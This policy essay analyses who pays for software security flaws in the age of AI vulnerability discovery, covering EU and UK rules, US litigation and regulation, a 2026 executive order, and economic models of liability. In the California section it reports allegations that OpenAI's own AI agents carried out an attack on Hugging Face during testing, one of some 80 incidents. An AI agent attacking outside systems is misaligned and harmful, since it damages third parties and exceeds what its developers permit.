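A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the maintainer and deal with it in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the code with the maintainer. This should make it harder for a vendor to fix only its own copy and leave other users exposed. But the Act sets no deadline for sharing the fix, so a vendor might still release its update before the maintainer is ready to release the fix.

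Volunteers who publish code outside any commercial activity have no duties under the Act. An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use is an "open-source software steward" and has lighter duties than a manufacturer. It must have a documented security policy and cooperate with regulators. It must also report exploited flaws to the extent that it helps develop the software, but regulators can't fine it.

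The PHP Foundation probably fits this definition. It has one full-time employee, and writing a policy won't add another, but companies that sell products containing PHP will have a legal reason to help fix flaws in it.

### Twenty-four hours to report an attack

The reporting rules took effect first, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, except that the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. These rules also cover products that were already on the market.

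Each report goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the team can delay this in exceptional circumstances. The exception makes sense because a collection of reports about unpatched flaws would be valuable to an attacker. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and if it is slow to do so, the authorities can warn them instead.

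The reporting platform opened on schedule but was fairly basic. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that manufacturers had to write notifications in English and enter each one in a web form because their own systems couldn't connect to the platform. A manufacturer that chose the wrong national team might have to submit its notification again. This is more of a nuisance for a small firm whose few engineers are also writing a patch than for a company like Microsoft, though small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The European Commission has until 11 September 2028 to report on how well the platform works.

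Palo Alto Networks presumably had to file a notification once it learned that attackers had exploited PHP flaws in its firewalls in the autumn. The PHP Foundation did not have to, because the article that extends the reporting duty to stewards takes effect only on 11 December 2027, although ENISA lists stewards alongside manufacturers. Help Net Security gives the same date.

The reporting duty covers only flaws that a malicious attacker has exploited. If a vendor uses Claude Mythos Preview to find 2,000 flaws in its own product, it has to report only those that attackers have exploited. This limit seems right, because thousands of reports about unexploited flaws could make it harder to spot the few that need urgent attention. But authorities won't learn from these reports which vendors have a large backlog of unfixed flaws.

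### Compensation for injuries in Europe

Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act don't compensate anyone, but an injured person can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, injured people there may have to rely on the older law for a while.

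The EU's new product liability directive counts software as a product, whether or not it comes inside a device, which settles an old dispute, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The directive also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. Liability is strict, but the injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them.

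A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts have to consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, so missing protection can be a defect even if the product otherwise works. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update while the product is still under its control. It can't avoid liability by showing that a criminal also contributed to the harm, and it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

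The last two rules remove two of the vendors' usual defences, and AI may weaken a third. A manufacturer can generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is plausible for a subtle flaw that experts missed for 15 years, but much less so once a publicly available model can find the same flaw in an hour.

The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used professionally. Only people can claim compensation, not companies. A bank that loses €10 million because of a flaw in its firewall would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national law. Since most attacks on businesses cause financial losses and no injury, the Directive may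 lead to far fewer claims than vendors fear.

Free and open-source software falls outside the rules if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. But a company that puts such software into a commercial product is liable for the resulting defects. The Cyber Resilience Act likewise places the burden on companies that sell volunteers' work rather than on the volunteers.

### What the AI Act adds

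The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the strictest ones apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Its examples of systemic risk include helping people attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

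These duties resemble what the largest developers already promise in their frontier frameworks, but the Commission can fine developers who break the law up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk.

A vendor that builds a product on someone else's model usually doesn't take on the model developer's duties. Under 2025 European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a leading model, ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that.

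The company may still have duties for the finished product. If it sells an AI system that controls the safety of a water supply, that system will have to meet the AI Act's "high-risk" requirements once they apply, including one on cybersecurity. But the Act doesn't count software used only for cybersecurity as a safety component, so a company that connects a powerful model to an automated attack-testing tool may face few duties under it. Riegler and colleagues argue that responsibility should follow control, and if they are right, this is a gap. The Cyber Resilience Act covers such a tool if the company sells it as software, but it mainly requires the product itself to be secure against attack.

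### Why American vendors seldom pay

An American hospital that loses money after an attack and wants to sue the vendor faces several obstacles, and the first is usually the contract. Software licences often provide the product "as is" and limit damages to what the customer paid, and courts generally enforce such terms between businesses. A hospital that paid $40,000 a year for a product and lost $3 million might recover $40,000 at most.

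The hospital could try to get around the contract by suing for negligence. But under the economic loss rule, American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. Courts reason that two businesses could have agreed on who would bear such losses. This makes sense when both can negotiate, but a rural hospital has little power to change Microsoft's licence. States apply the rule differently and allow exceptions.

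The hospital also has to prove that the vendor's mistake caused the loss. The attackers might have got in with a stolen password even without the flaw, and the logs needed to settle this may be missing. A court might decide that the attackers' crime broke the causal link between the vendor's mistake and the harm, although this is less likely if the vendor should have expected the attack.

These barriers aren't absolute. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta Air Lines pursue a claim of gross negligence against CrowdStrike over its faulty 2024 update. Courts are often less willing to enforce a limit on damages when the vendor was extremely careless. But extreme carelessness is much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake, and few customers can spend as much on a lawsuit as an airline can.

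### Regulators and government buyers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and according to Mondaq it has long treated a failure to take reasonable security measures as one of them. In 2016 the router maker ASUS settled FTC charges that flaws in its products had exposed customers' home networks, and agreed to 20 years of outside security audits. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so its main power is to impose an order and penalise the company for breaking it.

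State attorneys general have similar powers. California also lets consumers sue some businesses over data breaches caused by poor security, but these suits mostly target the company that held the data. That company may be a customer of the vendor whose flawed software let the attackers in.

The government has more influence over vendors when it is the buyer. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information must meet specific security standards or risk losing contracts. Suppliers that mislead it about security can face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security weaknesses. The settlement included no finding of liability.

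The government argued in that case that it didn't matter whether anyone had broken into the machines. This kind of claim therefore works like a duty to act before an attack, and avoids the difficult question of what an attacker would have done anyway. But it protects only the government as a buyer, so a town's water utility can't use it to recover money for a product it bought itself.

### The White House order of June 2026

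Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets out how the federal government should respond to AI that can find and exploit software flaws. President Trump signed it on 2 June. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real, and help decide which to repair first.

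Maintainers could then get one report of a flaw instead of duplicates from several companies, but the clearinghouse still can't require a vendor to patch it.

Under the order, the director of the NSA also decides which new AI models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and to work with the government to select those partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

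Thirty days may be enough to test a model, but vendors need more time to repair the flaws it finds. The government also gets access before trusted partners do, so its period doesn't by itself give software vendors any time with the model. The order helps vendors only if the government shares what it learns or developers then delay public release long enough to be useful.

The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It comes closer than the European laws to the idea that somebody should supply tools to those who can't afford them, but it gives that task to the government and makes it depend on available funding. Its provisions can't be used to create a compulsory licence for AI models, and it gives nobody a right to sue the government for failing to carry it out.

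### California's case against OpenAI

California is trying to apply existing law to a model developer. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

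The state's two main claims are that OpenAI violated consumer protection law by misleading the public about its safety practices and acting unfairly, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as public safety. Local governments in California have won public nuisance claims against companies that promoted lead paint.

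Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). His office says the attack was one of at least 80 incidents and accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The objection to being singled out is a good argument for industry-wide rules, but it does little to answer a claim about how OpenAI ran its own tests.

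The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* noted that no court had tested the allegations. The case will probably take a long time. If the nuisance claim succeeds, states may bring similar claims against software vendors, since thousands of insecure routers can also endanger the public. But a vendor could reasonably reply that OpenAI's own agents carried out the July attack, while a router manufacturer has usually only failed to stop someone else's attack.

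### Britain's voluntary code

Britain published its Software Security Code of Practice in May 2025. It has 14 principles for companies that sell software to other organisations, covering secure design, protection of the systems used to build the software, maintenance, and communication with customers. For example, a vendor should supply timely security updates, have a way for people to report flaws, and give customers at least a year's notice before it stops supporting a product.

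These principles are similar to parts of the Cyber Resilience Act, but the code is voluntary. A buyer such as a large bank can make it binding by putting it in a contract, but a small charity usually has to accept the vendor's terms. British vendors will have to follow the European rules for products they sell in the EU, and may find it cheaper to build one version for both markets.

Britain has binding rules for consumer devices that connect to the internet. Since April 2024, manufacturers have had to avoid easily guessed default passwords, provide a way to report flaws, and state how long they will supply security updates, though that period can be very short. Britain's rules for critical services, which Mondaq also describes, mostly place duties on the organisations that run those services, so a vendor that supplies a hospital's software may have fewer duties under British law than a manufacturer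 of internet-connected doorbells.

### An injured patient

Suppose a vendor sells a remote-access gateway to a hospital in January 2028. In March, a researcher reports a serious flaw in it. The vendor confirms the flaw but postpones the repair until autumn and doesn't warn its customers. In June, criminals use an AI agent to exploit the flaw and lock the hospital's laboratory system. A patient's test results arrive a day late, and she loses a leg to an infection that earlier treatment would have stopped.

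In the EU, the vendor has probably broken the law before the attack, because it had to deal with the flaw without delay. It also couldn't keep putting new gateways on the market with an exploitable flaw it knew about. It didn't have to report the flaw to the authorities in March, since nobody was using it. The 24-hour period begins when the vendor learns of the attack. If its worldwide turnover is €1 billion, the maximum fine is:

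€1 billion × 0.025 = €25 million

None of this money goes to the patient, so she has to bring a claim under the new liability rules, which she can do even though she never bought the gateway. If she shows that the vendor broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court must presume that the gateway was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise. She can also ask the court to order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, such as its emails about postponing the repair.

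The vendor's best argument is probably that a gateway isn't a safety product and that late laboratory results are too remote a consequence of its flaw. Courts haven't yet decided such a case under the new rules. But the vendor sold the gateway to a hospital and could expect that an attack might delay treatment, so the patient seems to have a good case. The criminals' role wouldn't reduce what the vendor owes her. The hospital couldn't use the same rules to recover the cost of restoring its systems.

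She could also try to sue the AI model's developer. She would have to identify the model and show that it was defective, perhaps because its safeguards were unreasonably weak, and that the defect helped cause her injury. Doing so would be very difficult if the criminals used a downloaded model or could easily have switched to another.

In the United States, the usual obstacles to suing a vendor would mostly block the hospital's claim rather than the patient's. The patient never agreed to the licence, and the economic loss rule doesn't normally prevent claims for physical injury. But she would have to persuade a court either that the vendor owed her a duty or that the gateway's software was a product, and courts have disagreed about whether software is one. The vendor's knowledge of the flaw would help her case because it made an attack easier to foresee.

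She would probably sue the hospital first, since it clearly owed her proper care. In a real Alabama case, a mother sued the hospital when her baby died after a 2019 ransomware attack. The hospital denied wrongdoing. The FTC might act against the vendor if it had advertised its gateway as secure, but neither that nor anything in the June 2026 order would compensate the patient for her leg.

If the flaw is in an infusion pump, EU medical device rules would apply instead of the Cyber Resilience Act, but the patient could still bring a product liability claim. US law is stricter about the pump than about the gateway that protects it, because since 2023 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to require makers of new connected medical devices to plan for handling flaws and supplying patches.

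Under European law, a great deal also depends on when the product was sold.

| Rules | In effect from | Products covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of exploited flaws | 11 September 2026 | All products within the Cyber Resilience Act, including old ones |
| New product liability rules | 9 December 2026 | Products that reach the market after that date |
| Other duties in the Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | Products that reach the market from that date, and older ones substantially modified after it |

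If the hospital had bought its gateway in 2024 and the attack happened this winter, the Cyber Resilience Act would require the vendor to report the exploited flaw within 24 hours but not to supply a fix. The patient would have to sue under the 1985 liability rules or ordinary negligence law. The 1985 rules would cover a gateway sold as a physical box, but it is unclear whether they would cover the same software sold as a download.

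## Would stricter liability lead vendors to protect people better?

Stricter liability would compensate victims, but its supporters mainly hope that vendors will take more care to avoid paying. Whether they do depends on which response is cheapest. A vendor could repair its product, but it could also raise its prices, stop selling to hospitals or avoid learning about its own flaws. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) surveys 123 articles from this decades-old debate, but all of them predate AI models that can search a product's code for a few hundred dollars.

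### What each rule would make a vendor do

Under strict liability, a company that sells firewalls would pay whenever a defect in its product let an intruder cause harm, so it would have a reason to make any repair that costs less than the payments it would avoid. A court wouldn't have to decide whether the company had been careful, but it would still have to decide which flaws count as defects, since all software has flaws.

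In *Standards for Software Liability* (January 2024), Dempsey argued that any liability rule has to answer "How buggy is too buggy?" He proposes a minimum standard for the product itself, based partly on a list of common software weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation keeps for the US government. Vendors would be liable for products that fell below it. For other flaws, a "safe harbour" would limit the liability of vendors that followed an approved development process. Schneier on Security's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) describes the resulting groups as easy flaws that the vendor should have fixed, hard ones that nobody could reasonably expect it to find, and those in between.

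Under this scheme the firewall company would remove the listed mistakes first. It might then put more effort into documenting its process than into improving its product. Ohio's existing safe harbour for data-breach lawsuits relies mainly on NIST standards. Choi writes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that those who hope such standards will settle software liability are hoping for a "quick-fix solution". Dempsey also thinks the existing standards focus too much on process, so he wants a floor for the product.

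Mandatory standards, like those in Europe's Cyber Resilience Act, apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. The company would meet them before selling its firewall, but it would have little reason to do more.

Government purchasing rules have a similar effect, but only on vendors that want government customers. In *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Lipner (2024) prefers this approach to lawsuits and wants vendors to be open about how they develop software. A company that sells firewalls to federal agencies would probably sell the same improved product to towns, but one that sells only to towns could ignore the rules.

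### Insurance that can sue

Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims could collect compensation. It could also improve security if insurers charged careless vendors more or made them test their code. But a vendor might simply pay the premium and change nothing. Dark Reading's *Software Security* reports that Progress Software had avoided liability for its customers' losses and planned to claim the full $15 million of its own cyber insurance.

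*Software Liability and Insurance* (Woods, 2024) proposes letting victims' insurers enforce the rules. After covering a hospital's losses from an attack, an insurer could sue the vendor whose flaw let the attackers in. Insurers see many incidents, so they can learn which products keep failing, and they can afford a long case. But software contracts often waive the right to sue or limit what the vendor owes. In one case, an insurer sought $2.4 million from the software company Accellion, including $2 million for a ransom. Accellion said it owed at most the customer's fees, about $42,000, and they settled without any payment.

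Woods, who worked for a company that sells cyber insurance, wants legislators to invalidate these waivers. His proposal also needs a liability rule, since an insurer that takes over a hospital's claim gets nothing if the hospital had no claim. With both in place, the firewall company would face insurers that know its record and sue repeatedly, which seems more likely to change its behaviour than an occasional lawsuit from a small town.

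### A levy on model developers

A levy would make AI companies help pay for software repairs. There is a good argument for this when AI has made an expensive repair necessary. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists several forms a levy could take, including taxes on AI companies' revenue, on tokens and on windfall profits. These are general options for taxing AI, so a government would still have to reserve the money for software repair.

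Help Net Security's *Big tech companies step in to support the open source security ecosystem* (2026) describes a voluntary version. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million to open-source security in March. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, told IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026) that the 500 most widely used open-source projects usually have one to five developers each. Giving each project one more engineer, at $200,000 a year, would cost:

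500 × $200,000 = $100 million a year

The grant would pay for an eighth of that, for one year. If the AI companies had combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would cover the full amount every year.

Arthur Mensch, CEO of the French AI company Mistral, has proposed that AI companies pay a levy on their revenue to support European culture in exchange for protection from copyright claims over their training data, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. A repair levy shouldn't include a similar bargain, because a developer that had paid for immunity from lawsuits over break-ins would have less reason to control its own agents.

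Some members of Congress want to make it easier to sue these developers. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers of AI agents liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). As reported, neither proposal would require the firewall company to repair anything.

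### What CSIS asks of Congress

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a law "requiring—or at least incentivizing" organisations to find and patch vulnerabilities and adopt AI-enabled defences. CSIS leaves the important choice between requiring and incentivising to Congress. It also wants Congress to fund this work for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

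CSIS suggests that companies in Project Glasswing and similar groups help agencies write minimum security requirements for software supplied to federal agencies and contractors. The requirements would apply six months after the government adopts them. The companies have the necessary expertise, but they would also be helping to write rules for their competitors.

CSIS also proposes better records of cyber breaches, with quarterly public reports that could serve as a scorecard for secure software. This may be its most useful idea for changing vendors' behaviour, because buyers can't reward secure products if they can't identify them. CSIS doesn't propose a rule on compensation. Google funded the report through Google.org.

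### Two economic models

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) presents a mathematical model of a software vendor, its customers and a government. Installing a patch is costly, so some customers don't do it, and each unpatched machine also puts other customers at risk. Attackers sometimes strike before a patch exists.

They compared three policies: making the vendor pay some or all of its customers' losses from zero-day attacks, making it pay some or all of the cost of installing patches, and requiring it to meet a government standard for security investment. The table shows their results for the case where the vendor can invest in making its software more secure.

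| Policy | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can increase security investment and overall benefit | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for patching | Can work best if the vendor pays the full cost | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap, but not if it is expensive |
| Government sets a standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Less effective than sharing patching costs, if those aren't too high |

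Making the vendor pay for losses works surprisingly badly. August's *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* explains that the vendor may invest more in security, but also tends to raise its price so that fewer people use the software and the vendor has fewer losses to cover. People who would have benefited from the software then go without it.

When vendors share the cost of patching, they encourage customers to patch, which also protects everyone else. A vendor could share the cost by giving a discount to customers who install updates promptly. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) studies a related idea, in which vendors charge customers for the right to decide whether to install updates.

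*The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay, 2011) models a vendor with no competitors that chooses how secure to make its product. In the model, the effect of liability depends heavily on how losses vary among customers. Releasing patches can help however losses vary, as long as patches are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to develop.

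In *Essays on Software Market*, an earlier version of this work, Kim (2007) found that subsidising customers' security would lead a vendor without competitors to make its software less secure. The same could happen if a levy paid for repairs that vendors should make themselves, so the money should go mainly to shared code that no single company would maintain.

These results come from models of simplified markets, and real vendors may behave differently. The models also cover only customers' losses. An attack on a hospital harms patients who never bought the software, so the models probably understate the case for making vendors pay for injuries.

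### What cheap searches change

AI could make zero-day attacks more or less common, depending on whether attackers or vendors search for flaws first. Attackers were first with PaperCut and Mozilla was first with Firefox, so it isn't yet clear which column of August and Tunca's table will apply in the coming years.

Faster attacks shift the balance towards the right-hand column even if the number of true zero-days stays the same. Steve Gibson told the podcast network TWiT (2026) that attackers now exploit a flaw an average of 10 hours after its announcement, compared with more than two years in 2018. VulnCheck's estimate is much longer. But for a hospital that needs a week to test a patch, a flaw that attackers exploit within hours is almost as bad as a zero-day.

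AI also increases the number of patches, which customers must pay to install. In August and Tunca's model, neither kind of liability works when zero-days are common and patching is expensive. Vendors can help lower that cost by making updates easy to install and reverse, so standards should require both where it is safe.

Cheaper testing strengthens the case for liability. Kim found that putting more liability on vendors improved security when security spending prevented losses greater than its cost. If a vendor can now find a dangerous flaw for a few hundred dollars, the threat of a lawsuit is more likely to make it look for flaws instead of just raising its prices.

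### Is it careless not to search?

A vendor is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable can change with technology. In 1932 the judge Learned Hand held a company responsible for lost barges because its tugboats had no working radios to receive storm warnings, though most tugboat companies didn't supply them either. Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, expect people suing over a break-in to argue similarly that AI tools show what reasonable security now looks like.

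The price of the search is only part of the cost, however. Suppose a $300 search flags 100 possible flaws, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs three hours to check each one:

100 × 3 × $100 = $30,000

Checking the results would cost 100 times as much as the search, not counting repairs. A company that sells firewalls to banks could still easily afford that, but it is a lot for a firm with three employees.

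Buying a subscription to an AI model also wouldn't show that a vendor had searched properly for flaws. In *The 'Mythos Moment'*, profserious reports that without supporting tools, the best models score only in the low 20s on standard measures of finding real flaws in C and C++ code.

Courts could reasonably expect vendors to use a good public model, though it would be unfair to blame a vendor that couldn't get access to Claude Mythos Preview for not using it. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* notes that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Courts could also reasonably expect more from a company that had early access to a better model.

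Vendors also can't fix every flaw at once. Linux developers published 5,803 kernel vulnerabilities in 2025, and the security company Mondoo found that attackers had exploited only one of them, IT Brew reports. A vendor that fixed the most dangerous flaws first and left 500 minor ones for later might have acted reasonably.

Courts will have to be careful with statistics about repairs, because maintainers aren't careless for failing to fix flaws that the finder hasn't reported to them. Simon and colleagues compare Anthropic's 97 known patches in May with an estimated 6,202 serious flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 530 of those flaws to maintainers.

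A sensible standard would require a vendor of widely used software to search its most exposed code for vulnerabilities with a good public AI model before each major release and periodically afterwards. The vendor should check the serious findings, fix the worst ones first, and tell customers how to protect themselves until the fixes are ready. A vendor that did none of this in late 2026 would probably deserve to lose a negligence case if a search would have prevented the harm.

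A court could test whether a vendor should have caught a flaw by having an AI model search for it. After an attack everyone knows where the flaw was, and a model pointed at the right file will probably find it. A fairer test would give the whole product to a model that was public before the attack, with a realistic budget and no hints, and repeat the search several times. If the model found the flaw nine times out of ten, the vendor should have caught it, but if it found the flaw once in 50 searches, the vendor was probably just unlucky.

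Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* (2026) warns that failing to use AI tools may come to count as negligent, but so may letting them change important systems without proper supervision. If courts punished only late repairs, they would encourage vendors to release untested repairs.

### Reasons a vendor might protect people less

Liability could discourage vendors from looking for flaws, because each scan leaves a list of known flaws that a victim's lawyer could use. The best answer is to make failure to look count against the vendor too, and to reserve the safe harbour for vendors that look for flaws and then repair them in a sensible order. A vendor that knew attackers were using a flaw and did nothing should get no protection.

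Liability could also lead people to publish less open-source code. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, quoted in Tidelift's *Software liability changes are coming. Are you ready?*, the US government said that responsibility shouldn't fall on the open-source developer of a component in a commercial product. European law makes a similar exception for volunteers, which should protect most of them, but a company that pays its staff to write open-source code might still decide that publishing it is too risky.

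Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that lawsuits could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". That seems exaggerated, but legal and testing costs would be harder on small vendors, which have far fewer customers to spread them over. Exempting all small vendors would be a mistake, because a small firm may make the controllers in hundreds of water plants. It would be better to set lighter requirements for low-risk products, whoever makes them, and to help small firms pay for tests.

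Evidence from other industries is mixed. Liability seems to have made American banks better than British ones at preventing card fraud. But banks control their own payment systems, so the comparison fits cloud companies better than firewall makers, whose customers install and configure the product. In the 1980s, lawsuits over side effects drove several American vaccine makers out of the market, and Congress responded with a no-fault compensation scheme funded by a small tax on each dose.

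### When one flaw bankrupts the vendor

One flaw can bring a vendor thousands of claims at once. Musser (2025) adds in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* that the losses spread to people the vendor has never heard of, and that the market may depend on a few companies. Four companies have more than half the market for software that protects individual computers, and bankrupting one of them could leave its customers less safe.

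A limit on damages seems an obvious solution, but it is hard to design. In 2020 a US commission, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, proposed limiting a vendor's liability to 15% of its annual revenue, without making clear whether the limit applied to each victim or to all of them together. If 425 large customers could each claim up to the limit, the total would be:

425 × 15% = 6,375% of annual revenue

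If the limit applies to all claims combined, victims have to rush to court before the money runs out. Musser suggests letting the vendor combine all the claims into one case, in which the court would divide a fixed share of the vendor's profits among the victims. Large customers couldn't leave the group to seek more for themselves.

Musser also considers the American liability system for nuclear power. Reactor operators must buy as much insurance as they can get and accept fault after an accident. If the damage exceeds the insurance, every operator pays an extra premium, and the government covers the rest. Musser thinks software companies are too different to share premiums this way. The system might suit the developers of the most powerful AI models better, because there are few of them and their models pose similar risks. They would also have a financial reason to watch one another's safety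 tests.

A mixture of rules looks better for software vendors than strict liability for every loss. Strict liability makes most sense for physical injuries, which are the most serious harms and are less likely than financial losses to affect thousands of customers at once. For financial losses, a vendor should pay if it broke a clear minimum standard or failed to take reasonable care, up to a limit that wouldn't bankrupt it. It shouldn't be able to avoid that duty through a contract that a customer, such as a small town, has no power to negotiate.

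### A harm no company could pay for

An engineered pandemic could cost far more than any DNA seller owns. Suppose a seller worth $50 million ships an order that leads to $1 trillion in losses:

$1 trillion ÷ $50 million = 20,000

If a seller with $50 million in assets could cause $1 trillion in harm, the threat of liability would make it consider only one 20,000th of that harm, because it can't lose more than it has. Making it liable for the full trillion would have no more effect than making it liable for $50 million. Compulsory insurance would help only a little, because no insurer could pay such a claim or work out a fair premium for a disaster that has never happened.

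It might also be impossible to trace the outbreak to a particular order, and compensation would come too late for those who had died. Prevention rules can be enforced before anyone is hurt. An inspector can send a seller a disguised test order and, if it ships the material, fine it or withdraw its certification. A careless seller should respond more to a modest penalty it is likely to face this year than to an enormous debt it will almost certainly never have to pay.

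The same reasoning applies to model developers, which are richer than DNA sellers but still couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic. CSIS wants the government to have 30 days to test the most powerful new models before release, including whether they could help with a catastrophic biological attack. Liability can be useful for smaller biological harms, such as a laboratory worker's infection, where the victim can identify the company responsible and the company can afford to pay.
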